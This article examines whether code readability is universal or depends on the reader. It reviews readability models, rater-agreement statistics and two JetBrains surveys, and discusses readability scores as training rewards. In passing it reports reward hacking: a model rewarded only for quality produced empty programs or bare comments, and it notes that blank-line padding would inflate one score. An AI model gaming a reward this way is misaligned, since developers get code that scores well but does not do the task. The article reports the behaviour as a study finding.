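# Is code readability universal, or relative to the reader and the codebase?

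## What a readability score is and what would make it universal

Code readability is how easily a person can read source code. Reading is much of a programmer's work. Someone fixing a fault first reads the code around it, and a reviewer reads a colleague's change before accepting it. Programmers now also read code written for them by a large language model (an AI system trained on huge amounts of text and code). Code can pass every test and still be hard for its maintainer to read, for example because the names are cryptic or the layout is unfamiliar to that person.

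Since 2008, researchers have built programs that predict how readable code is, and AI developers could use these predictions as a target when they train models to write code. One view is that readability is a property of the code, so a single score can serve all readers. The other is that it depends on the reader's expertise, knowledge of the subject and familiarity with the project's conventions.

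Current definitions of readability allow it to be either universal or relative. Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach*, report that researchers usually define readability as a subjective and mostly implicit judgment of how easy code is to understand. Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Code Readability Assessment*, define it as the ease with which a program can convey information to a reader, and point out that it therefore depends on the reader as well as the program.

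### Readability and understanding

From here on, readability means a reader's judgment of how easy a piece of code is to read, usually given on a scale from 1 to 5. Understanding is what the reader has grasped, which researchers measure with questions, tasks or reading time. A reader can find code readable and still misunderstand it. For example, if a function named "list_active_users" also deletes inactive users, a hurried reader may give it a 5 without realizing that it deletes anything.

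Some evidence suggests that the gap matters in practice. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of techniques for improving AI-written code, cites a meta-analysis of Cognitive Complexity, a metric that penalises nested code and breaks in its linear flow. Across about 24,000 ratings of 427 snippets, the metric correlated with the time readers needed and with how understandable they felt the code to be, but gave mixed results for whether they understood it correctly. A program trained on ratings therefore learns to predict opinions, and a higher score from it is weak evidence that anyone understands the code better.

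### From ratings to a score

Most existing scores come from one procedure, which Vitale and colleagues describe. Researchers collect snippets, which range from a few lines of code to a whole function, and ask several people to rate each one from 1 (completely unreadable) to 5 (completely readable). They average the ratings of each snippet; this average, or the majority verdict, is the pooled rating. They then divide the range of averages into labels such as "readable" and "unreadable", sometimes with "neutral" between them, and train a model to predict the label from the code. Buse and Weimer's pioneering data set, for instance, has 100 Java snippets with ratings from 120 people. Earlier models used features that researchers chose, such as line length or the number of identifiers (names that programmers give to things in the code). Later ones use neural networks that take in the code as text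 or as an image.

The resulting readability score predicts how the pooled raters would have judged the snippet. The model has no information about who will read the code, and averaging has already removed the raters' disagreements. Vitale and colleagues show a fragment that some raters scored 5 and others scored 1. If the raters had split evenly between the two scores, the fragment would average 3, the same as a snippet that everyone rated 3.

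A developer can use a readability score as the reward in reinforcement learning. The language model writes several solutions to a task, a program scores each one, and training makes higher-scoring solutions more likely. Sergeyuk and colleagues examined existing readability models with this use in mind, since a ready-made score would spare developers from collecting a large new set of ratings.

A reward can also come from comparisons. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, trained a family of reward models on more than 350,000 pairs of code samples, each with a preferred and a rejected version. Part of the collection comes from changes that open-source projects on GitHub had merged: the code after the change counts as preferred, the code before it as rejected. The training objective, known as Bradley–Terry, sets the probability that one version beats the other as

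*probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of preferred − score of rejected))*

Equal scores give each version a 50% probability of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring version about 88%. Training raises the preferred version's probability across all the pairs, while two added terms keep the scores within a moderate range and help the model keep its ability to predict code. The largest model picked the preferred version in 87.59% of the test pairs for readability and maintainability, against 75.45% for the best of the earlier reward models that Paul and colleagues tested. But 1,371 of those 1,499 pairs are themselves stylistic changes from GitHub that no reader rated, so the figure mostly measures how well the model predicts the direction in which projects change their own code. The model's input consists of the criterion, the task and the code, with no information about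 the reader or the project.

An easier method is to ask a general language model for a rating. Kadam cites a benchmark in which such ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is no correlation.

None of these rewards is usable alone. Kadam reports that when researchers rewarded a model only for code quality, it produced empty programs or bare comments, which contain nothing an automatic quality check would flag. The methods in the review that avoided this problem added a reward for correct code. Of 628 studies, Kadam found only five that used a learned reward model in training to improve readability or maintainability.

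### The parts of a rating

Whether one score can serve everyone depends on where the variation in ratings comes from. Psychologists who study taste split a rating into parts, and the same split works for code:

*rating = average + snippet effect + reader's strictness + reader-specific difference + noise*

The average is the mean of all ratings in the study. The snippet effect is how far a snippet lies above or below that mean for readers in general. Strictness is a reader's tendency to rate everything low or high. The reader-specific difference is how much clearer or less clear a reader consistently finds a snippet than expected from the snippet effect and the reader's strictness. Noise is the part of a rating that would change if the same reader rated the same snippet again.

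Two readers, Ana and Ben, each mark two snippets, A and B. In the first case, Ben is stricter than Ana. In the second, he gives the same two marks but swaps which snippet gets which.

| | Strictness differs: A | Strictness differs: B | Preferences cross: A | Preferences cross: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pooled rating | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Ben is one point stricter on average in both cases. In the first case this does no harm, because both readers rate A two points above B. The pooled rating shows the same gap, and a model that learns to write code like A pleases both of them. In the second case the snippet effect is zero, so the pooled rating gives training no direction. If we add a third reader who shares Ana's taste, the averages become 4 for A and 3.3 for B. Training would then push towards A, and Ben would keep receiving the kind of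 code he finds harder to read.

Leaving noise aside, the gap between one reader's ratings of A and B equals the gap in snippet effects plus the gap in that reader's specific differences. The reader's strictness affects both ratings equally, so it cancels. The reader's ranking departs from the general one only when the specific differences favor the opposite order and are larger than the gap in snippet effects. Smaller differences change the size of the gap but not the order, so a single score is adequate when the snippet effect dominates, even if readers don't agree exactly.

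Differences in raters' strictness are harmless only if the same people rate every snippet, or if each snippet has enough raters for the strict and lenient ones to balance out. When a different handful of people rates each snippet, a snippet that happens to get strict raters scores too low.

### Separating taste from noise

In the crossing example, Ben's ratings may reflect his own taste, or he may have been tired. With one rating per reader and snippet, the reader-specific difference and the noise appear only as a sum, so no calculation can separate them. A second rating makes it possible to separate them, because Ben's two ratings of snippet A share the first four terms of the formula and differ only in noise. The spread between the two ratings therefore measures the noise, and whatever recurs in both sessions beyond the snippet effect and his strictness is the reader-specific difference.

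Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, did this with pictures. They had 95 women rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 photographs of men's faces on a seven-point scale, and called them back a week later to do it again. About half the women judged by their own taste, and the results for that group show how far the balance can shift with the subject:

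| Share of the variation in ratings | Abstract paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Picture (the counterpart of the snippet effect) | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Rater-specific difference | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Strictness | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Noise | 22.6% | 18.2% |

A single score would keep most of the stable variation in how people rank the attractiveness of faces, but it would lose most of the stable variation in how they rank abstract paintings. If each woman had rated only once, the second and fourth rows would have merged, and a sceptic could have attributed all 69% for the paintings to carelessness.

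The two Java data sets that Vitale and colleagues analysed, Buse and Weimer's and a later one by Scalabrino and colleagues, have one rating for each reader and snippet. As a substitute for repeat ratings, Vitale and colleagues drew 384 pairs of snippets from each set, with both snippets in a pair rated by the same person, and looked for anything in the code that could explain the difference between the two ratings. They found no explanation for about 32% of the pairs in the first set and 23% in the second. Some of those pairs may reflect a preference that they failed to spot, but a good part of the disagreement in readability data is probably noise. Noise does little harm to the average of many raters, they note, but it is a serious obstacle to learning what one person prefers.

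### Measuring agreement

Studies of readability usually summarise rater agreement in one number. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement among people who rated the same snippet with the disagreement expected if the ratings were assigned to snippets at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means more disagreement than chance would produce. Researchers like it for surveys because it handles missing ratings and varying numbers of raters. Alpha falls when raters differ in strictness, when they find different code readable, or when their ratings are noisy. A low alpha therefore does not establish that readability is relative, since careless raters would also produce one.

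The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the snippets. It is 1 when the snippet accounts for all the variation and 0 when knowing which snippet a person rated does not help predict the rating. Some versions count differences in raters' strictness as disagreement, and others ignore them. Researchers can also compute shares for the other terms of the formula. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* reports shares for the voice or face, the rater, the combination of the two, and the remainder. It treats only the combination as evidence of personal taste, because a difference between raters may come from how they use the scale.

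An ICC can describe the reliability of one rater or of an average of several, and the two can differ greatly. If single raters have a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of *k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)*. With *r* at 0.2, ten raters reach 0.71, 47 raters reach 0.92 and 120 raters reach 0.97. In the painting ratings, any two women agreed only weakly, with correlations of about 0.2, yet the reliability of the averages was 0.92. Leder and colleagues report this as Cronbach's alpha, which is a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha. They warn that a high value can greatly overstate how far people agree. It means that another group of similar people would produce nearly the same averages, even if most individuals in both groups disagreed with those averages.

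### Universal, relative or partly shared

If readability is universal, reader-specific differences in the formula are small compared with the snippet effect, and most disagreement among raters comes from strictness and noise. Adding raters would then improve the score, and a reward based on that score would help nearly everyone.

The relative position holds that the stable differences are large. Industrial Logic, a software consultancy, gives a practitioner's version: ["Clarity is a feature of the relationship between an artifact and its audience."|S7] 

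Industrial Logic argues that clarity is mostly familiarity. Norwegian road signs are perfectly clear to people who read Norwegian, and programmers from different companies are used to different styles. A team can therefore make its code clearer to its members by rewriting it or by getting them used to the way it is written. The same account raises the possibility that teachers of "readable" style have been making their pupils familiar with one style among several. If so, agreement between raters would partly reflect shared training, making it weaker evidence that readability is universal.

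An intermediate view is that readers share some judgments of readability, while the rest are relative. Almost everyone might rate a badly indented fragment with one-letter names below a tidy version of it, but readers differ over short idioms, the density of comments and how finely to split up a function. How large the shared part looks depends partly on the snippets in the study. Leder and colleagues deliberately chose pictures that varied widely in appeal, because a uniform set can make private taste look larger than it is. This matters a good deal for a reward, which has to rank solutions from one model working on one task. Those solutions probably resemble each other more than the snippets in a rating study do. The snippet effect would then be smaller, and a difference between readers that hardly counted in the study could decide which solution a given reader prefers.

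Some of the remainder that sets Ben apart from Ana may be common to everyone on his team, who have read the same code for years, and only the rest may be particular to him. *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues, 2024) similarly suggests that matching a model's output to its users' idea of readability may be possible only within one company, or among developers with similar views on coding practice. If the team's share is large, a reward could target a repository, the code that one project maintains, without learning the taste of each person who works on it.

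## One score from 120 students' ratings: Buse and Weimer's model and its successors

If most of what makes code readable is common to all readers, a program trained on pooled ratings should predict the pooled rating of code it wasn't trained on. Buse and Weimer (2010) built the first general program of this kind in *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*. Researchers still test new models on the ratings Buse and Weimer collected in 2008.

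### What the students rated

Buse and Weimer cut their 100 snippets from open-source Java programs. Each snippet contains exactly three simple statements, such as an assignment or a function call, plus any comments, blank lines or loop headers around them. The snippets average 7.7 lines. Buse and Weimer kept them this small to remove the context and complexity of the code and study only its low-level details.

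The raters were 120 students at the University of Virginia: 17 from first-year courses, 63 from second-year courses, 30 from third- or fourth-year courses and 10 graduate students. Each student rated all 100 snippets from 1 to 5, so differences in strictness between students did not favor any snippet. The instructions did not define readability beyond reminding students that it meant their own judgment of how easy the code was to understand.

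The model uses 25 features that a program can count, such as line length, indentation, and the numbers of identifiers, comments, blank lines, parentheses and loops. Most are averages per line, and some are the highest value in any one line. The distribution of average ratings had two peaks, with a dip between them at 3.14, so Buse and Weimer labelled snippets above that value "more readable" and the rest "less readable". They trained ten kinds of classifier on nine tenths of the snippets and tested them on the remaining tenth, rotating until each snippet had been in the test set. The best three classified 75% to 80% of the snippets correctly.

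The number of identifiers per line and the number of characters per line predicted the ratings best, and students gave higher ratings to code with fewer of both. Comments were a third as predictive as the strongest feature, and the average length of identifiers was not predictive at all. Buse and Weimer suspect that programmers mostly add comments to code that is already hard to read, which would offset any improvement the comments make.

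### Closer to the average than the average student

The model's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.63 with the average ratings, while individual students' ratings had a correlation of 0.56 on average. For rank order (Spearman's correlation), the figures were 0.71 for the model and 0.55 for the students. The students did better only on the two measures that compare a rating with the snippet's most common rating, one counting exact matches and the other also crediting near ones. Buse and Weimer concluded that their metric is "just as good" as a human.

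A model can match the average rating more closely than a typical student does. Each student's rating combines the snippet effect with that student's own preferences and some noise. Averaging 120 ratings removes nearly all of both, so each student differs from the average by their own preferences and noise. The model trains on the averages and gives the same snippet the same score every time, so it differs from the average only where its features miss something. A formula that captured the snippet effect exactly would have a correlation of 1 with the average but still 0.56 with a typical student.

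A typical student's ratings have a correlation of 0.56 with the average, so roughly 31% of their variation (0.56 squared) follows the average. The other 69% is reader-specific difference and noise, which one rating per snippet cannot separate. Two students' ratings would then have a correlation of about 0.31 with each other. The model's correlation with the average is 0.63, so if its errors are unrelated to a given student's peculiarities, its correlation with that student's ratings is about 0.63 × 0.56, or 0.35. The model therefore predicts one student's ratings slightly better than another student's ratings do. No score that ignores the reader can do much better than 0.56 for a typical student from this group.

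The same numbers also support a single score. With a correlation of 0.31 between individuals, the average of 120 students' ratings has a reliability of 0.98, and a model with crude features can predict a good part of those averages. The average is therefore a stable target for a developer who wants one reward for everybody.

Agreement also grew with training. Shape of Code (2012), a blog that reanalysed the ratings, found a Krippendorff's alpha of roughly 0.2 among first-year students, 0.4 among second-year students and 0.45 among the most advanced undergraduates. The rise could mean that people learn to recognise readable code as they gain experience, or that four years of teaching at one university made the students familiar with one style. The graduate students, who came from more varied backgrounds, broke the upward trend, which fits the second explanation a little better. Buse and Weimer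 acknowledge that uniform instruction may have biased their raters, and warn against treating the model as universal.

### From 25 features to 3, 104 and a neural network

With 25 features and only 100 snippets, a model can easily fit accidents in the data. Posnett, Hindle and Devanbu (2011), in *A Simpler Model of Software Readability*, cut the features to three: the number of lines, the Halstead volume and the entropy of the characters. The Halstead volume is *N × log₂(n)*, where *N* counts all the operators and operands in the code and *n* counts the distinct ones. The entropy is low when a few characters make up most of the text, and high when many different characters occur about equally often. The model is

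*z = 8.87 − 0.033 × volume + 0.40 × lines − 1.5 × entropy*

*probability of "more readable" = 1 / (1 + e^−z)*

A snippet with 40 operators and operands, 20 of them distinct, has a volume of about 173. If it has eight lines and an entropy of 4.5, the formula gives a 40% probability that it is "more readable". If we spread the same symbols over ten lines, the probability rises to 60%. Volume and the number of lines alone explain about half of the variation in the average ratings, which means that much of the 120 students' agreement was about the density of symbols in a snippet.

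The example also shows why a score that predicts ratings well can be a bad reward. Adding ten blank lines to the end of the snippet would raise the probability from 40% to about 97%, if the entropy stayed the same. Buse and Weimer similarly warn that although blank lines are a strong positive feature in their own model, adding five after every line need not make code any easier to read. The people who wrote the rated code weren't trying to raise the score, but reinforcement learning would train a model to do so.

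In *A General Software Readability Model*, Dorn set out to cover longer code and more languages. More than 5,000 people, 1,800 of whom had worked in industry, rated 360 samples of up to 50 lines in Java, Python and CUDA (a language for programming graphics processors). Buse and Weimer's tool gave 0% to a Python sample with several short functions of the same shape, though two thirds of its raters gave it a 4 or 5. The tool gave 94% to a CUDA fragment of mostly disabled code, though two thirds of its raters gave it a 1 or 2.

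Dorn therefore added features for what a reader sees on the screen: whether equals signs line up, how large the blocks of each highlighting color are, and whether identifiers contain English words. The model measures regularity by treating the indentation of successive lines as a signal and splitting it into slow and fast waves. Code with a regular shape needs only a few of these waves. Dorn reports a correlation with human ratings 2.3 times as high as in earlier work.

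In the larger group of raters, operators and numbers in the code best explained the students' ratings, while people with industry experience gave more weight to whitespace. Across all the languages combined, line length mattered most, but within one language other features, such as the use of operators, often mattered more. Some features seem to help nearly everyone, but how much each one matters depends on the reader and the language.

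Later models gained accuracy mostly by adding detail. Sergeyuk and colleagues describe two of them. Scalabrino and his co-authors had nine computer science students rate 200 Java methods, combined these ratings with the two older data sets, and trained a classifier with 104 features, including new ones for the words in identifiers and comments. Mi and colleagues replaced hand-made features with a neural network trained on the code as an image, a sequence of words and a grid of characters. The reported accuracies are 80% for Buse and Weimer, 83% for Posnett and colleagues, 85% for Scalabrino and 85.3% for Mi, but they are only roughly comparable because the test data differ.

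### Bugs and later changes

A score that only reproduced classroom opinion would have no reason to predict anything else about the code. Buse and Weimer ran their model on 15 open-source Java projects, with over two million lines of code, and compared its verdicts with three signs of trouble:

| Sign of trouble in a function | Share of "less readable" functions with the sign | Share of functions with the sign that the model called "less readable" |
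|---|---|---|
| FindBugs, a program that searches for likely faults, reports one | 90% | 48% |
| The text changes before the next release | 89% | 49% |
| The log of changes mentions a bug | 92% | 51% |

For the FindBugs test, Buse and Weimer balanced the numbers of faulty and clean functions, so the 90% is far higher than it would be in ordinary code, where faults are rarer. The model missed about half of the faulty functions, but its "less readable" label was rarely wrong. Readability scores also reflected changes to a project over time. When JUnit, a testing tool, introduced a completely new interface, the share of its functions with a score below 0.5 rose from 58.9% to 71.4%, and FindBugs reported more defects per line. Dorn found that less readable code was 2.2 times as likely to contain defects that an analysis program reports.

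These results are good evidence that the pooled score measures something in the code, though it isn't clear that it measures readability. Longer functions have more room for faults, and Buse and Weimer describe no control for length. Their model is sensitive to length. When Posnett and colleagues ran it on Lucene, a search library, it classified every function above about 200 lines as less readable. The score's link with bugs may therefore be partly due to function length.

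### Language models as raters

A large language model can rate code without anyone choosing features for it. *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoReEval, a benchmark for measuring how closely such ratings match human ones. It has 656 snippets from the data sets of Buse and Weimer, Dorn and Scalabrino, including unit tests (short programs that check other code). Ten models, from the small Phi-3 Mini to GPT-4o, rated the snippets from 0 to 20 and gave a short reason for each rating. The researchers varied the prompts and the settings that control how random a model's output is, and collected over 1.4 million ratings.

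Some prompts listed general good practice, such as clear names and indentation. Others gave six criteria that developers had agreed on most in earlier research, such as flat nesting, an obvious goal and one action per line. The developer-based criteria brought the ratings closer to the human ones for structured code such as unit tests, and improved the explanations, but the scores also became more variable. In *Back to the Future*, Wang and Barr (2026) describe the benchmark's agreement with human ratings as moderate but variable.

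The prompts also asked the model to judge as a junior or as a senior developer. Ouédraogo and colleagues report that this framing affects the model's scores and reasons, and see it as an easy form of personalisation. But the human scores in the benchmark are pooled ratings, so agreement with them cannot show that a "senior" prompt reproduces the judgment of senior developers.

Wang and Barr tested newer models, including their own, BTTF. BTTF uses language models only to measure how predictable code is. For each piece of code, a small language model gives the probability *p* of what comes next, and the surprisal is *−log₂(p)*. A name with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a name with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Names that suit their context therefore have lower surprisal than misleading or garbled ones.

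Five of BTTF's 11 features are surprisals of this kind, such as those of identifiers or of the values the code assigns to variables. Four are simple counts, such as the length of the longest line, and two measure how scattered the meanings of the names and operations are. A linear regression combines the features into a score. An increase in any feature lowers the score, and this stayed true across the 15 combinations of underlying language models that Wang and Barr tried.

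They tested the models on six data sets with 1,100 samples in all. The figures below are rank correlations with the human ratings. To test BTTF on each data set, they trained its regression on the other five. Mi's network here predates the model with 85.3% accuracy.

| Human-rated code | Three-feature formula | 104-feature model | Dorn's model, rebuilt | Mi's earlier network, rebuilt | GPT-6.1 Sol | BTTF |
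|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 three-statement Java snippets | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| 200 Java methods | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| 360 snippets in three languages | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 304 Java classes | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 119 AI-written Java snippets | 0.32 | 0.34 | −0.05 | −0.15 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 17 short Java programs | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.38 | −0.06 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
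| Average | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

BTTF has the best average, but nearly all of its lead over GPT-6.1 Sol comes from two data sets, Buse and Weimer's and one with only 17 programs. The 17-program set counts as much in the average as the one with 360 snippets. On the other four data sets, both models score 0.57 and the three-feature formula scores 0.48. Wang and Barr could see all six data sets when they chose BTTF's features, so it might score lower on a new one.

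GPT-6.1 Sol's scores have a correlation of 0.21 with the students' ratings. The students gave one snippet an average of 2.6, which puts it in the bottom sixth of the set. GPT-6.1 Sol's response listed the snippet's one-letter variable, unexplained Boolean values and overlong last call, but still gave it 18 out of 20. Wang and Barr conclude that the model fails to weigh the problems it finds. Undergraduates in 2008, looking at three statements without context, may also have had different standards from the people who rated the other sets. GPT-6.1 Sol matches the ratings of AI-written code much better, and we can't tell from a low correlation with one group's average whether the model or the group is unusual.

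Agreement is much better when the difference in readability is large. Wang and Barr took 200 classes from well-maintained Java and Python projects and damaged each in up to 13 ways, such as shortening names, removing comments or inserting unrelated code. GPT-6.1 Sol scored the damaged version lower in 95.5% of the Java cases and 92.7% of the Python cases, and BTTF did so in 93.8% and 87.6%. The three-feature formula did so in 33.5% and 46.0%. Its volume term depends only on the total number of symbols and the number of distinct ones, so replacing every name with nonsense barely affects it.

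Nobody rated the damaged versions, but few readers would dispute that most of these changes make code worse. This supports the intermediate view, in which readers agree about large differences in readability. But a reward often has to capture smaller differences.

### Short snippets, sharp thresholds and length

The accuracy figures for the older models overstate how good the models are, partly because of the labels. With a cut-off at 3.14, snippets averaging 3.1 and 3.2 get opposite labels, though readers could hardly tell them apart. If researchers leave out the "neutral" snippets in the middle, the rest are easier to classify, so accuracy rises without any improvement in the model. The omitted snippets would include those the raters disagreed about, which matter most for deciding whether readability is relative.

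Wang and Barr kept every sample and scored the full ranking. On that test, their rebuilt version of Mi's earlier network averaged 0.28 and did slightly worse than chance at ranking the AI-written code. They also show a famously compact function that computes the day of the week, with a table of numbers hidden inside a string. All five developers who rated it gave it a 1, but four of the older models ranked it above at least 74% of the samples.

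Code size is another limit. Posnett and colleagues note that no human ratings of whole functions or classes existed when they wrote, so neither their formula nor Buse and Weimer's model had any support at that scale. Their formula still classified long functions as readable or unreadable, but they could not check whether it was right.

In *Put The “Code” Back In “Code Comprehension Study”*, Chin and Holmes (2026) compared the usual metrics with length in lines for 604,000 methods from 49 large open-source projects in five languages. Length accounts for 91% of the variation in the number of characters, 86% for identifiers, 83% for Halstead volume and 71% for McCabe complexity, which counts the possible paths through the code. Studies that only use short snippets hold length nearly constant, so they cannot show how much it matters. A model trained on code of all lengths, however, may learn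 little besides length. Used as a reward, it would push a language model towards short methods, whether or not splitting the code up helped the reader.

Their data also suggest why earlier studies contradict each other. Java methods of 15 lines or fewer average 235 characters, with a standard deviation of 171, so the average length of 16 such methods picked at random is typically off by about 43 characters. Two careful studies with a handful of snippets each can therefore reach different conclusions about which features matter. Conclusions can also differ with the method of analysis. Buse and Weimer, Posnett and colleagues, and Mi's group analyzed the same students' ratings in different ways, and each named a different set of decisive features.

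Comments are the clearest case. Some studies find that they help, others find no effect, and one finds that they hurt. Chin and Holmes found that commented methods tend to be longer than uncommented ones, and more complex even at the same length. This matches Buse and Weimer's suspicion that programmers comment the code that needs it. A model trained on ordinary code could then learn to penalise comments because they appear alongside difficult code, even if each comment made its method easier to read.

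Chin and Holmes did not test any readers. They assume that someone understood each method because developers had reviewed and maintained it, so their study shows how the metrics depend on each other, not which methods readers prefer. Code metrics do no better when researchers test them against measured understanding. In Chin and Holmes's data, the Java framework Spring Boot stood out because none of its methods was longer than 27 lines, although no automatic rule enforces this limit. They suspect that strict reviewers keep the methods short. If so, the people who maintain that code share a standard for length that a general model would not reflect.

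Buse and Weimer assumed that each rater weighed the features a little differently, and they proposed a model for one person or organisation as future work. The models that followed still gave each snippet a single verdict. Vitale and colleagues returned to the same ratings to predict individual developers' ratings.

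## Two JetBrains surveys: developers at large disagree, colleagues agree

The students who rated Buse and Weimer's snippets attended the same university, so their agreement may partly reflect shared teaching. Developers who maintain the same code might come to agree in a similar way. Two surveys by researchers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, seem to show this. In the large one, 390 programmers from many companies hardly agreed on which AI-written Java code was readable. In the other, ten JetBrains developers agreed well. But the surveys differed in much more than their raters, and their headline numbers for agreement may not measure the same thing.

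### The large survey

To study how readable AI-generated code is, Sergeyuk and colleagues had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo write Java solutions to 64 puzzles from Code Golf, a website of programming challenges. They used a basic, an intermediate and an expert prompt, and kept 120 solutions that ran, made sense and had no more than 50 lines.

Earlier studies had mostly left raters to decide for themselves what readability means. To give their raters a common starting point, Sergeyuk and colleagues first interviewed 15 Java developers, five each at beginner, intermediate and advanced level. They used the psychologist George Kelly's repertory grid technique. The interviewer shows three snippets, and the developer picks the two most alike and explains how the third differs. Each explanation becomes a pair of opposites, such as flat code against overly nested code. The interviews produced 123 pairs, which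 a Java developer, a data analyst and a cognitive psychologist sorted into 12 aspects. The table shows how often each group mentioned each aspect.

| Aspect | Beginners | Intermediate | Advanced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code structure | 12 | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| Code style | 4 | 7 | 4 | 15 |
| Naming | 5 | 3 | 6 | 14 |
| Sufficient context | 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Familiar patterns | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
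| Reading flow | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Number of actions on a line | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Understandable goal | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Code length | 1 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Nesting | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual organisation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Magic numbers (unexplained values) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each group had only five people, so the differences between the columns mean little. Sergeyuk and colleagues point out that three of the aspects (an understandable goal, sufficient context and familiar patterns) concern the code's meaning and were missing from earlier readability research. All three also depend on what the reader already knows.

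The 390 programmers had taken part in JetBrains research before, though not in these interviews. Each rated about seven randomly assigned snippets, first on the 12 aspects with a five-point scale and then as readable or not. Although everyone had considered the same 12 aspects, their final verdicts agreed only slightly more than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.14 (0 is chance level). Alpha was 0.04 among beginners, 0.10 among intermediate developers and 0.16 among advanced ones.

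Agreement rose with experience, as it had among the students. Shape of Code's figures of up to 0.45 for those students cover only the snippets with the least spread in ratings. Across all 100 snippets, alpha was about 0.13 for first-year students, 0.28 for second-year students and 0.33 for the most advanced undergraduates. The beginners' 0.04 in the JetBrains survey is a shaky estimate, because only 36 of the 390 programmers called themselves beginners, and at seven snippets each they gave about two verdicts per snippet.

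Programmers agreed more often than an alpha of 0.14 might suggest, because most of them found most of the code readable. The majority called 93 snippets readable and 16 unreadable, and the other 11 had no clear majority. If 70% of all verdicts were "readable", two verdicts picked at random would match 58% of the time. With an alpha of 0.14, two verdicts on the same snippet would match 64% of the time. If nearly all the snippets are fairly readable, raters have few chances to show that they also agree on which code is less readable.

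Sergeyuk and colleagues also tested four of the older readability models against the survey's majority verdicts, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing. Scalabrino's model reached 0.325, while those of Mi, Posnett and Dorn all lay between −0.04 and 0.04. Posnett's formula classified 118 of the 120 snippets as readable, and the majority did not judge either of the other two unreadable. Sergeyuk and colleagues concluded that the models were poor guides for training a language model. They suggested that if readability is so subjective, developers may have to adjust a model for each case or split readability into simpler measures.

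### The company survey

Sergeyuk and colleagues then asked ten Java developers at JetBrains to rate 30 AI-written snippets, this time with the overall verdict also on a five-point scale. Their agreement on readability, measured by the intraclass correlation (ICC), was 0.78. They also agreed well on structure, nesting and whether the code had a clear goal, but less on naming (0.67) and familiar patterns (0.53).

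The paper's abstract says the ten developers had similar coding experience, but it ranged from one year to more than ten, so experience hardly explains why they agreed. Sergeyuk and colleagues suggest that they agreed because they share a codebase. People who work on the same code see the same names and layouts every day and review each other's changes, so they could plausibly develop a common idea of what reads well.

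### One rater or the average of ten

Koo and Li (2016) count ten forms of the ICC in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* and ask researchers to specify which one they used. The company survey uses their labels to describe the agreement as moderate to good, but it does not specify whether 0.78 is the reliability of one developer's ratings or of the average of all ten developers' ratings.

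The earlier formula for the reliability of an average, known as the Spearman–Brown formula, also works in reverse. If 0.78 belongs to the average of ten developers, the reliability of one developer is

*0.78 / (10 − 9 × 0.78) = 0.78 / 2.98 = 0.26*

In the other direction, if we treat the large survey's alpha of 0.14 as the reliability of one rater, the average of ten such raters has a reliability of

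*(10 × 0.14) / (1 + 9 × 0.14) = 1.4 / 2.26 = 0.62*

| Raters | One rater | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers in the large survey | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| JetBrains developers, if 0.78 is for the average | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| JetBrains developers, if 0.78 is for one rater | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Buse and Weimer's most advanced undergraduates | 0.33 | 0.83 |

If the second row's interpretation is right, the colleagues agree with each other somewhat more than the strangers do, and slightly less than undergraduates who had only their courses in common. The large survey also collected about 23 ratings per snippet, and the average of 23 such ratings has a reliability of 0.79. The averages from the 390 programmers described as disagreeing would then be as reliable as those from the ten colleagues described as agreeing.

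There is evidence for both readings of the 0.78. For its ICC method, the company survey cites *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019), which analyzes the formulas for a single rater. That is a hint that the researchers used one of those formulas.

The size of the figure, however, makes it more likely that 0.78 is the ICC for the average of ten developers' ratings than for a single rater. A single-rater ICC cannot exceed the share of the variation that is left after noise. When Leder and colleagues had people rate the same pictures twice, noise made up 18% to 23% of the variation. If ratings of code are about as noisy, a single-rater ICC can be at most around 0.8. A single-rater figure of 0.78 would then mean that the ten developers had almost no differences in taste or strictness, and that each agreed with a colleague nearly as well as with their own ratings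 a week later. Yet these developers differed noticeably on familiar patterns. Only the researchers' analysis code or the raw ratings could confirm that the figure is for the average.

### What is left of the contrast

If 0.78 is for one rater, the gap between the surveys is large and needs an explanation. If it is for the average of the raters, the comparison is between 0.26 and 0.14, and any one of several differences between the surveys could explain most of that gap.

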